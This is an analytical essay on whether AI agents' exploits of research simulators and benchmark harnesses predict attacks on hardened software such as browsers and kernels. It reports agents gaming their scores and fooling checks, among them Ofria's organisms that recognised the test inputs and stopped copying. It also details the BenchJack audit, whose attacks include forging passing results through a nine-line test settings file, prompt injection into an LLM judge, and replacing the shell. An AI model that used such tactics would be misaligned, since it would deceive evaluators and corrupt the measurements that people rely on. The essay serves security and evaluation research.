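# What bugs found in research environments show about attacks on hardened software

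## Code written with and without an attacker in mind

Researchers train and test AI agents inside software. A simulator imitates a physical world or a game and returns the result of each action, while an evaluation harness gives the agent its task, runs its actions and computes its score. Agents often do well by exploiting faults in this software instead of using the skill under study. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) collects accounts of agents doing things that the developers had thought impossible. Some observers see such cases as a small-scale preview of what very capable AI could do to the software that protects banks and phones. Others answer that physics simulators aren't written to keep intruders out, so breaking one shows little about breaking a web browser. Their disagreement rests on a distinction that security engineers have drawn for decades, between code that only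 has to work and code that has to keep working while someone tries to make it fail.

### What a threat model changes in the code

A threat model states who might attack a system, what they can do and what the system must protect from them. W3C's *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026), a draft from the web standards body, defines an asset as anything of value, a threat actor as the source of the danger to it, and an attack as the way a threat comes about through some weakness. Under the guide, developers writing a threat model describe the system and how data moves through it, discuss the threats, and give a response to each one. The response can be to do nothing, provided the developers have chosen it knowingly.

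Writing a threat model changes the program. Suppose a website shrinks the photographs its users upload. A developer who thinks only of users will read the picture's width and height from the start of the file and set aside enough memory for a picture of that size, because cameras record those numbers correctly. A developer with a threat model notices that the file comes from a stranger and so crosses a trust boundary, the line across which the program must check data or commands before relying on them. She compares the stated size with the data that follows and rejects the file if they disagree. She also runs the shrinking program under an account that cannot read the customer database, so that an attacker who takes it over gains little. Microsoft describes both habits as standard practice in its guidance for developers, *Perform secure design review and threat modeling*, and advises them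 to assume that the other layers of defence have already failed.

A threat model helps only to the extent that it lists the right assets. *Programming Satan's Computer* (Anderson and Needham, 1995) describes a prepayment electricity meter that took tokens bought in a shop. The designers protected the amount of money recorded on the token but forgot to protect the tariff code. People could therefore make tokens with a tariff of a fraction of a cent per kilowatt hour, which kept a meter running almost forever.

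### Accidents and adversaries

Ordinary testing runs a program on the inputs its users are likely to give. This is a sensible way to find accidental failures, because the faults that would affect the most users turn up soonest. A fault triggered by one input in a trillion will almost never affect an ordinary user, but an attacker who finds that input can make the program fail every time.

In a classic comparison, Anderson and Needham wrote that most engineers program "Murphy's computer", where things go wrong at random. Designers of security protocols instead program Satan's computer, which gives answers that are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". Schneier drew the same distinction in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, where he described reliable programs as withstanding random faults and secure programs as withstanding an intelligent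 opponent who tries repeatedly.

Their evidence came from protocols that two computers use to establish who they are talking to. These consist of perhaps two to five messages, about as small as a program gets. Needham had co-designed one in 1978. Alice sends Bob her name and a random number, encrypted so that only Bob can read them. Bob replies with that number and one of his own, encrypted so that only Alice can read them, and Alice proves who she is by sending Bob's number back. The attack starts when Alice opens an honest conversation with a third person, Charlie. Charlie re-encrypts her first message for Bob and passes it on as if he were Alice. Charlie can't read Bob's reply, so he forwards it to Alice, who takes it for Charlie's own answer, decrypts it and returns Bob's number to Charlie. Charlie sends the number to Bob, who is now sure that he is talking to Alice. Every message is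 well formed, and no test with honest participants would have shown a problem. Nobody published the attack for seventeen years, and a comparable flaw in another published protocol lasted twelve.

An AI agent in training falls somewhere between random accident and deliberate attack. It tries enormous numbers of actions and repeats whatever raises its score, and this directed search will reach rare states of a program that the developers' tests never covered. Code that withstands ordinary accidents can therefore fail when such an agent uses it, even though the agent has no notion of attacking anything.

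### Bug, vulnerability, exploit

Suppose an agent in a test harness has to write a program that sorts lists of names. A scoring script runs the program on twenty lists and compares each output with the correct answer, which it reads from a file called expected.txt. The file is in the agent's working folder, where the agent may change anything. The script never checks whether the file has changed.

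That omission is a bug, a behaviour of the program that its designers did not intend. An agent could write a program that returns every list unsorted, copy the unsorted lists into expected.txt, and score twenty out of twenty. This is an exploit, a sequence of actions that turns a bug into a gain for whoever uses it. Real harnesses have had similar flaws. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* (ddkang) points out that SWE-Lancer, a programming benchmark, stored its test files where an agent could overwrite them. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known coding benchmark that accepts test results from a container the agent's code can alter.

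The bug is also a vulnerability only if it lets someone break a rule the system was meant to enforce, and the script alone doesn't show whether there is such a rule. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which govern the main public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, tie the word to the violation of "an explicit or implicit security policy" and advise against counting behaviour that has no security impact. A student who runs the harness on her own laptop to check her own sorting program breaks no rule by editing her own file, so for her the script only has a bug. If a company chooses its AI supplier by the score, the score is an asset that the agent can falsify, and the same line of code is a vulnerability. A third operator may care only about keeping the agent away from the rest of the machine. The edited file doesn't matter to him, because it is in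 a part of the machine he had already conceded to the agent.

Production software shows the same dependence. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers, set out what they protect in *The Linux Kernel threat model*, part of the kernel's documentation. For instance, one user must not be able to read another's private files. The developers treat a crash caused by a maliciously crafted disk image as a regular bug, because attaching a disk is already an administrator's privilege and administrators are responsible for the disks they attach. They class a way around one of the kernel's extra protections as only a weakness if there is no demonstrable way to profit from it. Tarreau (2026) introduced this text in May with the patch *Documentation*, explaining that automated tools were finding bugs all over the kernel and driving up the number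 of security reports, most of which described regular bugs.

The number of vulnerabilities in a project therefore depends partly on what its developers have promised about security. A project that has promised nothing can have thousands of bugs and, strictly speaking, no vulnerabilities. Vulnerability density, which is known vulnerabilities divided by the amount of code, has the same problem.

### What the hardening methods remove and what they leave

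A hardened target is production software whose developers expect attackers and have therefore audited it, fuzzed it and added protections. The methods differ a lot in which bugs they catch, and the scoring script is a convenient example to test them on.

In an audit, people read the code and the design with an attacker's aims in mind. An auditor who asks who can write to expected.txt will find the flaw in minutes. But audits depend on somebody asking the right question and having time to ask it of every line. Needham's protocol was published and only a few messages long, yet experts missed its flaw for seventeen years.

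Fuzzing tests a program with a very large number of inputs instead of reasoning about its code. The tool often makes new inputs by altering earlier ones that reached new parts of the code, and it watches for failures such as crashes. Fuzzing is good at finding malformed files that make a program write past the end of its memory. It has trouble getting past checks that random data almost never satisfies, such as a digital signature. It also doesn't detect when a program does the wrong thing without crashing, so a fuzzer could run the scoring script for a year without revealing the forged answers.

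Memory safety is a guarantee, usually from the programming language, that a program accesses only memory it is allowed to use. C and C++ do not provide it, and attackers have long used memory errors as a main way to take over programs written in those languages. Rust, Go and Python prevent most memory errors. The rest can come from code that a programmer has deliberately exempted, C libraries that the program calls, or faults in the compiler or interpreter. Memory safety does not prevent logic errors, so the scoring script could still contain them even if it is written in Python, as it may well be.

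Mitigations make the bugs that remain in a program harder to exploit. Address space layout randomisation (ASLR) places a program's code and data at unpredictable addresses, so an attacker who can corrupt memory does not know which address to target. A stack canary is a secret value stored beside the address a function will return to, and the program stops if that value has changed. These mitigations have no effect on a script that is running exactly as written. Even where they do apply, an attacker can often get past one by using a second bug, such as one that leaks an address, so they make attacks more difficult and slower.

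A sandbox confines untrusted code so that an attacker who takes it over gains little. V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, keeps the objects that a web page can manipulate in an isolated region of memory. Corrupting one of them gives no access to anything outside that region, and an attacker generally needs a further vulnerability to get out, as Brumley (2026) explained in *Teaching AI to Find Real Vulnerabilities*, a talk to AI engineers. The attacker can still exploit flaws in the isolation itself, or anything valuable that the designers have left inside the region. Moving expected.txt out of the agent's reach would completely fix the example, but even the strongest sandbox would not protect the score if the file stayed inside.

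Formal verification is a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification. For the properties in the specification, it covers every input, which no amount of testing can do. It doesn't check anything the specification omits or the proof assumes, such as that the processor follows its manual. One could correctly prove that the script's score always equals the number of outputs matching expected.txt, and the exploit would still work. Anderson and Needham noticed something similar about the logics of their day. Most of the work was in stating a protocol precisely, and after that the bug was usually obvious. More complex tools that tried to account for the cipher's mathematical properties still seemed unable to deal at all with one kind of attack, in which a cheat finds a new key that makes an old encrypted message read as something else.

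### From toy programs to browsers

Brumley, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University who also works for the security company Bugcrowd, classifies hacking tasks along two axes. One is the difficulty of the target, which ranges from toy programs, through synthetic programs and those written for hacking contests, to average open-source software and then hardened systems. The other is what the attacker does with a flaw: trigger it, crash the program, read and write memory at will, or run any code. A report that an AI "hacked" something is hard to interpret without knowing both, because it could mean that the AI crashed a browser or that it took full control of a toy program.

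*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) uses the JavaScript engine V8 as its hardened target. V8 ships in Chrome, Microsoft's Edge and much server software, runs on billions of devices, and is protected by its own sandbox, ASLR and stack canaries. Google offers $10,000 for the first working takeover of the deployed version through any one of the bugs studied, even though those bugs are already public. Lee and Brumley contrast V8 with the targets in earlier tests of AI hacking, which were small programs, entry points built for fuzzers, or software with its defences switched off.

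For the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest between automated hacking systems, the American defence research agency DARPA paid experts to write programs with known flaws. According to Brumley, the agency spent $60 million on the design, and half of the programs also contained vulnerabilities that the experts had not known about. That security experts write unintended bugs even into small programs is a reason to expect worse from code written without an attacker in mind.

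Simulators and harnesses do not appear on Brumley's scale, and their size is a poor guide to where they belong. A physics simulator can be as large as any ordinary open-source project, and its developers may have tested it thoroughly for accuracy. But they treat the agent as a user and draw no trust boundary between its actions and the state of the simulated world, so the program is near the toy end of the scale in resistance to attack. The agent also has more freedom to keep trying than most attackers do. The kernel developers exclude from their threat model any attack that needs an unrealistic number of attempts, such as billions, reasoning that ordinary monitoring would detect it long before it succeeded. An agent in training can make as many attempts as the computing budget allows, usually with nobody watching for an intruder.

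A harness often mixes code written with and without an attacker in mind. It often runs in a container, a kind of sandbox widely used in production, while the scoring code inside may do as little to guard against an attacker as the script with expected.txt. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) observes that benchmark designers have traditionally assumed a trusted setup, and that even benchmarks for hacking skill cannot withstand the skill they measure. An agent asked to find a subtle flaw in a well-vetted cryptographic library, in a test run on an average Linux machine, may find it easier to escape the container than to do the task. A harness therefore belongs on the scale where its weakest part does, however strong its other parts are.

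Not all production software is hardened against attackers. Under the kernel's threat model, a driver, the code that operates a piece of hardware, only has to handle devices that follow their specification. If a hostile device breaks the specification and the driver misbehaves, the developers treat the fault as a regular bug, not a security vulnerability, unless they have documented that driver as hardened against hostile input. Even software that protects money may not be hardened. Anderson and Needham describe a large British bank whose cards carried the customer's PIN in encrypted form with nothing to link it to the account number. A criminal with a card-encoding machine changed the account number on his own card to someone else's, then used his own PIN to withdraw that person's money.

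A claim about "real software" has to specify which software, because an old device driver may have more in common with a physics simulator than with V8. If an agent breaks a lightly hardened program, how much can we infer about its chances against a heavily hardened one?

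## Three views of what an exploited simulator shows

One view is that an exploited simulator previews attacks on hardened software, so we can learn a good deal about those attacks from it. Another is that we can learn very little, because nobody was guarding the simulator. A third is that the exploit is evidence only about the agent, and that we have to examine the hardened program separately. All three views can start from the same two cases, which Dharna and colleagues retell in *AI Finds A Way*.

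### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues had two teams of AI agents play hide-and-seek inside MuJoCo, a physics simulator. One to three hiders face one to three seekers in an arena with movable boxes, two ramps and randomly placed walls. The seekers can't move for the first 40 per cent of a game, which gives the hiders time to prepare. After that, the hiders gain a point at each step if all of them are out of sight and lose one if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers get the opposite score. An agent can push itself along, turn, grab the nearest object, or lock an object in place so that only its own team can unlock it. Agents get no points directly for using boxes or ramps.

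The agents learned by reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely when reward follows them. After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes and locking them. The seekers needed another 75 million games to learn to push a ramp up to a shelter and climb in. Ten million games later, the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them there before the seekers could move. Baker and colleagues expected the contest to stop there. But after 380 million games, or roughly 91 billion time steps, the seekers began bringing a box to one of the locked ramps, climbing from it onto the box, and riding the box across the arena to the shelter.

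Riding works because an agent moves by applying a force to itself, whether or not it is standing on the ground. If it is standing on a box that it has grabbed, the force moves both. The designers had assumed that an agent, like a person, needs something to push against, but their code didn't require it. The hiders eventually responded by locking every box before they built anything, though teams of one or two often ran out of time.

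OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Emergent Tool Use*, says that agents find unintended ways to exploit an environment "quite often". In early versions the arena had no outer edge, and the agents exploited that too. According to Dharna and colleagues, hiders learned to pick up a wall during the preparation time and run backwards with it forever, keeping it between themselves and the seekers, so that they always won. Packt Hub, a technology site that summarised the announcement, says they ran off with a box, and only in rare cases. The published experiments suggest that the frequency depended on the set-up. When Baker and colleagues left out the walls and allowed one player a side, the hiders settled on running away behind boxes. With up to three players a side, the agents went on to build shelters and fight over ramps. The designers responded by adding walls and taking ten points from any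 agent that strayed too far outside an 18-metre square.

The hiders then found that if they pushed a ramp into a corner at a particular angle, it went through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. The designers had assumed that walls are solid, and this time the simulator had code to enforce the assumption. MuJoCo calculates the forces between objects that touch, and those forces normally keep a ramp inside, but at that angle they didn't. The ten-point penalty didn't discourage this because it applied to agents that left the arena, not to objects. In a simpler version of the game, the designers also took points away for carrying an object out.

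The published game counts cover the main stages of the contest, not these two exploits, but they give an idea of the scale. One standard run included 132 million games in 34 hours, more than a thousand a second.

### A controller trained on predictions

In the other case, a neural network replaced the simulator. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) used a level of the video game Doom in which monsters throw fireballs from the far side of a room and the player has to survive for as long as possible, up to 2,100 time steps or about a minute. The researchers recorded 10,000 games in which the player moved at random, and trained a network on the recordings to predict what the player would see next and whether the player would die. A second, much smaller program, the controller, chose the player's moves and practised only on the network's predictions.

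In early experiments, the controller found ways of moving that kept the monsters from firing at all in some simulated games. If a fireball did start to form, the controller could move in a way that made it disappear. These moves don't work in Doom itself. The network simulating the game had learned from random play, and its predictions were wrong in the situations the controller moved into, which random play rarely produces. The controller also received the network's internal memory as an input, which Ha and Schmidhuber compared to giving a player access to the inside of the game engine.

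This kind of training only works if the predictions are right wherever the controller goes. Ha and Schmidhuber didn't check this during training, but they tested each controller in the real game afterwards. They used a setting called temperature to make the predictions more random, so that a trick that relied on one precise sequence of events would often fail. They trained controllers at five temperatures and compared how many time steps each survived on average.

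| Temperature | Steps survived in the learned model | Steps survived in real Doom |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A player moving at random survived 210 steps in real Doom, slightly longer than the controllers that had looked almost invincible in the learned model. Not all of this gap came from clever exploitation. At a temperature of 0.10, the monsters in the learned model fail to shoot whatever the controller does, so any controller would score close to the maximum. The best result in the game came at 1.15, and by 1.30 the noise made the task too hard to learn well. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), the conference version of the work, claims only that the added uncertainty "helps prevent" the controller from using the model's imperfections.

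The controller had far fewer attempts than the hide-and-seek agents. Each round of training tested 64 versions of it on 16 games each, for a total of 1,024 games. Ha (2018), in *World Models Experiments*, reported that 200 rounds, or about 205,000 games, were enough for decent results and took four or five hours. He continued his own run for almost 1,800 rounds, or 1.8 million games, with little further improvement. These figures are only a rough guide to what the controller that exploited the simulator needed, because they describe a later one trained with the added noise.

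### The case that nobody was guarding the code

Someone who thinks that these exploits reveal little about hardened software could argue as follows.

1. The designers left constraints implicit, so the code didn't enforce them.
2. The agents reached the flaws through ordinary actions, such as pushing and grabbing, and had no barrier to get past first.
3. Attempts were almost free. A failed game cost very little computing time, and the next game started afresh.
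4. Nobody was defending the program. No one had tried to break it beforehand, and the designers made repairs only after they had seen an exploit.
5. A hardened target differs in all of these respects.

It would follow that success against simulators is poor evidence of success against hardened targets. This argument is a reconstruction, but its first premise comes from Dharna and colleagues, who observe that human players respect unwritten constraints through common sense, while an AI agent is "bound only by what is actually implemented". The conclusion they draw from this is more worried than the argument's.

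Box riding fits the premises well. The designers assumed the rule about pushing against the ground but never wrote it into the program. The agents broke it by moving and grabbing, which the program allowed from the start.

Repairs also worked in many cases, as expected if the bugs came from a lack of attention. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 accounts from researchers who use simulated evolution, in which a program makes many varied candidates, keeps the best-scoring ones and copies them with small changes. In one account, Karl Sims evolved creatures made of blocks to swim in simulated water. Some reached impossible speeds by twitching small body parts, because the simulator calculated motion in steps and its errors built up when things moved quickly. When he evolved creatures to jump, some knocked two corners of their bodies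 together, which triggered a fault in the collision code and threw them into the air. After repairs to the simulator, the creatures evolved ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

Charles Ofria's account comes closer to a contest with a defender. Ofria studied digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, and in one experiment he wanted to stop them evolving to copy themselves faster. He measured every new mutant in a separate test environment and deleted any that copied faster than its parent. Copying speed rose anyway, because the organisms had evolved to recognise the test inputs and stop copying. He then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the normal environment. The organisms evolved to sometimes skip the tasks that sped up their copying, so some of them passed the test by luck. Finally, he tracked copying speed down each family line as the organisms ran,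 and removed any that would have outpaced its ancestors. Two of his three defences failed, but the last one worked, and he was defending against a blind process of mutation.

The premise about implicit constraints is too broad. MuJoCo had code to keep ramps inside the walls. In another of the accounts that Lehman and colleagues collected, William Punch and a group of physicists used evolutionary search to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, relying on the physicists' well-tested model of the forces between atoms. The search put all the atoms in the same place, and the model gave this arrangement an excellent score. The physicists corrected the model, but the next run broke a different law of physics, and they ended the collaboration. Both programs enforced a constraint well enough for normal use, but poorly when a search looked for exceptions. A defender of the argument can accept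 this and reply that nobody had enforced the constraints against an opponent, which still separates a simulator from a hardened target.

The premise about unlimited attempts needs a larger correction, because it separates the simulator from a bank's server but not from a web browser. Monitoring can cut off repeated attempts on a bank's server, but anyone can download a browser and run billions of inputs through it at home without its developers knowing. The browser differs from the simulator because it has already been searched for bugs. Baker's agents were the first to search their arena, whereas browser developers have run their own fuzzers for years and fixed much of what they found, so an attacker has to find something that a large earlier search missed.

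The search that exploits simulator bugs is closely related to the search used to test software. Lehman and colleagues describe work from 1997 in which Robert Feldt evolved a controller for the brakes that stop aircraft on a carrier's deck. The search quickly produced nearly perfect landings. The controller applied a braking force too large for the program to store, so the stored number rolled over and the simulator sometimes recorded no force at all. Insights from this accident led to theories about using evolution to find software bugs, and that work helped start a field of automated testing. Such overflows are also a familiar source of vulnerabilities in production code. Some simulator bugs are therefore of a kind that also makes real software vulnerable, and the case for discounting them rests mainly on how thoroughly defenders have already searched the hardened software.

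### The case that every design leaves something out

The opposite argument starts from the designers' surprise.

1. Anyone who designs a system works from a mental model of it, and the model leaves things out.
2. Designers of hardened systems are no exception. Their audits, tests and proofs cover the assumptions that somebody thought of.
3. A search that keeps whatever succeeds doesn't depend on the designers' model, so it can find behaviour that the model leaves out.
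4. A stronger search finds more of this behaviour.

On this argument, a strong enough AI will find exploitable flaws in hardened systems as well.

In processor design, for example, one omission lasted about two decades. To save time, a modern processor guesses which instructions a program will need next, starts on them, and discards the results if it guessed wrong. Designers treated the discarded work as if it left nothing important behind. In January 2018 researchers published Spectre, an attack that makes the processor guess wrong and read secret data during the work it later discards. That work leaves a trace in the processor's cache, a small and fast memory, and the attacker recovers the secret by timing later reads. Even a program with no bugs of its own could leak its secrets this way.

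Dharna and colleagues recount an experiment by Bird and Layzell in which a search process found a similar physical omission. Bird and Layzell used simulated evolution to set the switches on a real circuit board, aiming to produce a steady wave of 25,000 cycles a second. They withheld capacitors, the components that usually set the timing in such a circuit. Evolution produced a circuit with a nearly perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed that its output wasn't steady. The circuit was using the metal tracks on the board as an aerial and amplifying radio signals from nearby computers, which the experimenters hadn't considered. Those signals looked stable for the two thousandths of a second over which the scoring program measured them.

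Dharna and colleagues conclude from cases like this that typical constraints become less reliable as optimisers become more capable, and that a system that can reach its goal by leaving its intended sandbox will do so. This is the published statement closest to the argument above. But they were writing about anecdotes from research, and extending their conclusion to audited browsers and operating systems is a reconstruction.

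Interconnects' *Setting ourselves up for exploitation* also treats exploited simulators as a warning, calling them "the canary in the coal mine". Its concern is not break-ins but learning systems that companies apply to video recommendations or people's email, where a crude measure of success could do damage. But one of its points also applies to hacking. A robot that learned to cheat in a simulator usually can't repeat the trick in the physical world, because the simulator's bugs don't exist there. With software that handles bank accounts or email, a bug that an agent finds in a copy of the program is also present in the version people use. That removes one reason for dismissing the hide-and-seek exploits, namely that MuJoCo only approximates physics, because an agent looking for bugs in a browser works on the browser's actual code.

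Some experimental evidence supports the claim that stronger search finds more. Baker and colleagues varied how much experience the agents learned from at each update. The agents got as far as locking up the ramps with batches of 32,000 or more, but never with batches of 16,000 or 8,000. However, the researchers also thought that the game's possibilities were limited and that the agents would probably not get past the six strategies they had found. A stronger search can stop finding anything new once a target's possibilities are exhausted.

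An omission may also be too expensive to find. Baker and colleagues ran a variant of their game in which seekers earned points by collecting food and hiders had to protect it. They expected the hiders to build a fort around the food. Instead, the hiders used the preparation time to push the motionless seekers into a corner and wall them in. A rule that took points from hiders who went near the walls, meant to keep them close to the food, made this harder to discover:

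- without the rule, the strategy emerged after about 35 billion samples of experience;
- with the rule in force after the preparation time, it took about 70 billion;
- with the rule in force for the whole game, it took about 140 billion, and the hiders kept their distance from the walls by pushing the seekers with a long box.

People who expect hardened systems to fall can point out that the obstacle never stopped the agents. But it was only a small rule, not aimed at this strategy, and each tightening still doubled the amount of search needed, which supports those who doubt that hardened systems will fall. Hardened software has many obstacles that its designers put there deliberately. If each one multiplies the search needed, ten of them could put an attack out of reach for a long time. The argument's conclusion is about a "strong enough" AI, with no level of strength specified, so it could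 be true and still give no reason to expect an attack on any particular target in the next few years.

How an agent searches for exploits also matters. A seeker that rides a box sees a hider and scores within seconds. An attack on a browser may need several correct steps in a row before the attacker gains anything, and an agent that learns only from its score would get no sign that its early steps were correct. Agents built on language models can read source code and plan, so they depend much less on such signs. Dharna and colleagues argue that models of this kind bring the old habits of exploitation into new areas and can make them worse. The experiments with game-playing agents therefore can't show whether today's systems would exploit a browser.

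### The case for separate evidence

A more cautious argument accepts the exploits as real findings and limits what anyone may conclude from them.

1. Whether an agent succeeds depends on the agent and on the target.
2. An exploit shows that the agent searched widely enough to reach a flaw and that it used what it found.
3. An exploit also shows that this particular target had at least one flaw within reach.
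4. It doesn't show how many flaws another target has, because that depends on the other target's code and on what people have done to harden it.
5. The published cases don't even show how common flaws are in simulators, because researchers picked them for being surprising.

If so, each kind of target needs its own evidence. This view is also a reconstruction, though Brumley's way of grading hacking results comes close to it, because he considers both how difficult the target was and what the attacker managed to do.

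The two original papers directly support this view, because each kept the learning method fixed and changed the environment. When Baker's game had one hider and one seeker, the hider ran away behind boxes if there were no walls, but the pair went through all six strategies if there were. Ha and Schmidhuber's controllers did worse than random in real Doom after training at one temperature and very well after training at another. No one could have predicted either result from the learning method alone.

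The point about selection is also sound. Lehman and colleagues received 90 submissions and published what they called a "greatest hits" collection. Dharna and colleagues chose 26 anecdotes for their own. This was a sensible way to show that surprises happen in many fields, which was both groups' aim. But neither collection gives a count of the projects in which agents simply did the task, so nobody can calculate a rate from the anecdotes. The papers therefore provide no basis for concluding either that agents break most simulators or that they rarely do.

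An agent's readiness to use flaws probably carries over to other settings better than anything else an exploit reveals. Dharna and colleagues include a case from StarCraft II, a strategy game, in which researchers trained agents to win small battles. The agents learned to run out of the area in which the training software controlled them. The game then handed their units to its built-in AI, which fought competently, so the agents' scores rose and training seemed to be going well. The trick didn't depend on physics or on a fault in the combat rules. The agents used whatever raised the score, in this case a piece of someone else's software. The same training would probably produce agents that use such opportunities in other programs, though whether those programs contain any is a separate question.

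Exploited simulators provide some evidence about how well experts judge what a search can reach, so the argument goes too far if it implies that they should not affect our expectations about hardened software. Baker and colleagues knew their own game well and wrongly believed that they had seen its last strategy. The carbon physicists trusted their model and were wrong twice. If experts often make such mistakes, we should have less confidence in a security engineer who says that a browser is safe, though perhaps only a little less, because attackers regularly show security engineers where they were wrong and most builders of simulators never get that kind of correction.

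Exploits also provide evidence about the agent's ability. An agent that finds a flaw in a simulator after other agents have failed is probably a better searcher, which would give it a better chance against any target that still has flaws. The size of that effect is hard to judge from simulators alone, and working it out properly takes a probability model. Insisting on separate evidence also has a practical drawback. The clearest evidence that an AI can break the best-defended targets is a case in which one has done so, and people preparing defences would like to know earlier.

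### Questions of fact between the views

Much of the disagreement is about things that people can measure.

1. **Does hardening a research environment remove its bugs?** If the bugs come from neglect, exploits should become rare once a team repairs an environment with an opponent in mind. If every design leaves something out, new exploits should keep appearing after each repair. Sims's swimming creatures fit the first expectation and the carbon model fits the second. Both are single cases, and neither involved a serious attempt at security. Audits of the benchmarks that researchers use to test AI agents are a better source.

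2. **How many bugs does each kind of code contain?** Anyone who dismisses simulator exploits because nobody was guarding the code needs hardened code to have far fewer bugs that an attacker can reach. If the difference turned out to be small, the dismissal would lose most of its force. A large difference would still leave open whether the remaining bugs are enough for an attacker.

3. **What has AI found in code that people had already audited and fuzzed?** Browsers and operating systems written in C and C++ are the obvious place to look, because defenders have searched them for years. A long list of serious new findings would mean that the earlier searches left a lot behind. A short list would be harder to interpret, since it could mean either that the code is nearly clean or that the AI wasn't good enough.

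4. **What is left when a language or a proof rules out whole classes of bug?** Memory-safe and formally verified programs are the hardest test for the claim that every design has exploitable omissions. That claim leads one to expect flaws in whatever the proof assumed or the specification left out. It matters how many there are and whether an attacker can do anything with them.

5. **How far is a bug from a working attack?** In the hide-and-seek arena there was no distance at all, because a seeker that could ride a box had already got what it wanted. In a hardened browser, an attacker who can corrupt memory may still have to defeat the mitigations and escape from a sandbox. If AI systems find many bugs but rarely get through those later stages, bug counts will overstate the danger. If they get through easily, hardened software loses much of the advantage that it has over a simulator.

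## Whether hardening an evaluation harness removes its bugs

In 2026 two groups of researchers tested whether repairs make exploits rare. They had AI agents attack the harnesses behind well-known benchmarks and other agents repair them, then attacked the repaired harnesses.

### The BenchJack audit

In May 2026, Wang and colleagues at Berkeley published BenchJack, an auditing system built around a coding agent (Claude Code in their experiments). The agent first reads a benchmark's code and maps where a tested model's output reaches the scoring code. It then searches for flaws, guided by a list of eight classes and ordinary tools that scan code for dangerous patterns. Finally, it writes a complete attack and runs it. The attack must start the benchmark in the official way, must not alter the benchmark's files beforehand, and may use only information and actions available to a model during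 a real test.

The audit covered ten benchmarks, whose tasks included programming, machine learning, using websites and managing networks. BenchJack produced a working attack on every benchmark, and on nine it reached a near-perfect score without solving any tasks. On the tenth, AgentBench, the attack worked on one of five task types and received credit for 300 of 903 tasks.

BenchJack passed all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified using nine lines in a settings file. Each task gives an agent a real problem report from a software project and asks for a patch to fix it. The harness applies the patch and runs the project's tests in the same container. Before the tests, it restores the test files it knows about but leaves any new files where the agent put them. The testing tool automatically loads this kind of settings file, and the nine lines make it record every test as passed.

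### Eight ways across a trust boundary

Wang and colleagues based their eight classes on earlier reports of agents cheating on benchmarks. Each class describes a different failure at a trust boundary.

1. Isolation failure: the agent works in the same environment as the scoring code, so there is no real boundary between doing the work and marking it. SWE-bench Verified has this flaw.
2. Answers shipped with the test: the agent can reach the answer key. NetArena, a benchmark about managing networks, published 5,000 questions with their answers in its public code repository.
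3. Remote code execution: the harness treats the agent's data as commands. In AgentBench's database tasks, the scoring program would run a suitably punctuated answer as Python code.
4. Prompt injection: a language model marks the answers and can't tell the answer from its own instructions. WebArena, which tests agents on websites, pasted the agent's text straight into the judge's prompt.
5. Weak string matching: the harness checks the answer, but too loosely. Many WebArena tasks accept any answer that contains the right word, so one answer listing every number from 0 to 999 passes a good many of them.
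6. Evaluation logic gaps: some route through the scoring code skips the check. In MLE-bench, which uses old machine-learning competitions, a submission that makes the scorer crash gets no score, and later code doesn't count a missing score as a failure.
7. Trusting untrusted output: the harness accepts a result that the agent could have written. FrontierSWE, a set of 17 very long programming tasks, reads the final score from a folder that the agent can write to.
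8. Excessive permissions: the agent has powers over the wider machine that the task doesn't need. AgentBench ran its database container with administrator rights and a connection to the program that controls every container on the host.

The sorting script with its expected.txt file has at least three of these flaws: isolation failure, answers shipped with the test, and trust in untrusted output.

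BenchJack reported 219 flaws, but some of them only give an attacker more options and are not working attacks by themselves. Unneeded internet access, for instance, does no harm until there is something useful online. Most of the flaws affected either a single task or every task in the benchmark. Isolation failures and trust in untrusted output enabled the most winning attacks, because an attacker can use them without considering any particular task. Fixing dozens of a benchmark's flaws could therefore still leave one that allows a perfect score.

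### One round of patches

Wang and colleagues then gave each successful attack, with the list of flaws behind it, to a second coding agent and had it patch the benchmark. Almost all of the original attacks stopped working. They also ran BenchJack again on the patched versions, letting it look for new attacks.

| Benchmark | Tasks won before patching | Tasks won by a new attack after patching | Share after patching |
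|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE | 17 of 17 | 17 of 17 | 100% |
| MLE-bench | 74 of 75 | 74 of 75 | 99% |
| Terminal-Bench | 241 of 241 | 228 of 241 | 95% |
| SkillsBench | 79 of 88 | 79 of 88 | 90% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 of 500 | 400 of 500 | 80% |
| NetArena | 5,000 of 5,030 | 3,487 of 5,030 | 69% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 of 731 | 171 of 731 | 23% |
| AgentBench | 300 of 903 | 135 of 903 | 15% |
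| OSWorld | 369 of 369 | 29 of 369 | 8% |
| WebArena | 812 of 812 | 52 of 812 | 6% |

The patches cut the attacker's success by more than half on only four benchmarks. Many of the failures came from patches that blocked the attack the defender had seen without fixing the flaw that allowed it. On SkillsBench, a set of coding tasks, the first attack replaced the testing tools with small fakes. The patch deleted suspiciously small programs before each test, so the next attack padded its fakes with thousands of characters of comments. OSWorld, which tests agents on a desktop computer, includes some impossible tasks in which the right response is to declare failure. An agent could collect those points by declaring failure at once. The patch required it to take a few other actions first, so the next attack waited a few times before declaring failure.

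A cleverer patch to Terminal-Bench made the harness print a secret random marker before and after the test results and ignore anything outside the markers, which would stop an agent from printing fake results. But the agent had administrator rights in the container where the tests ran. It used them to replace the shell, the program that launches the tests, and the false results then appeared between genuine markers.

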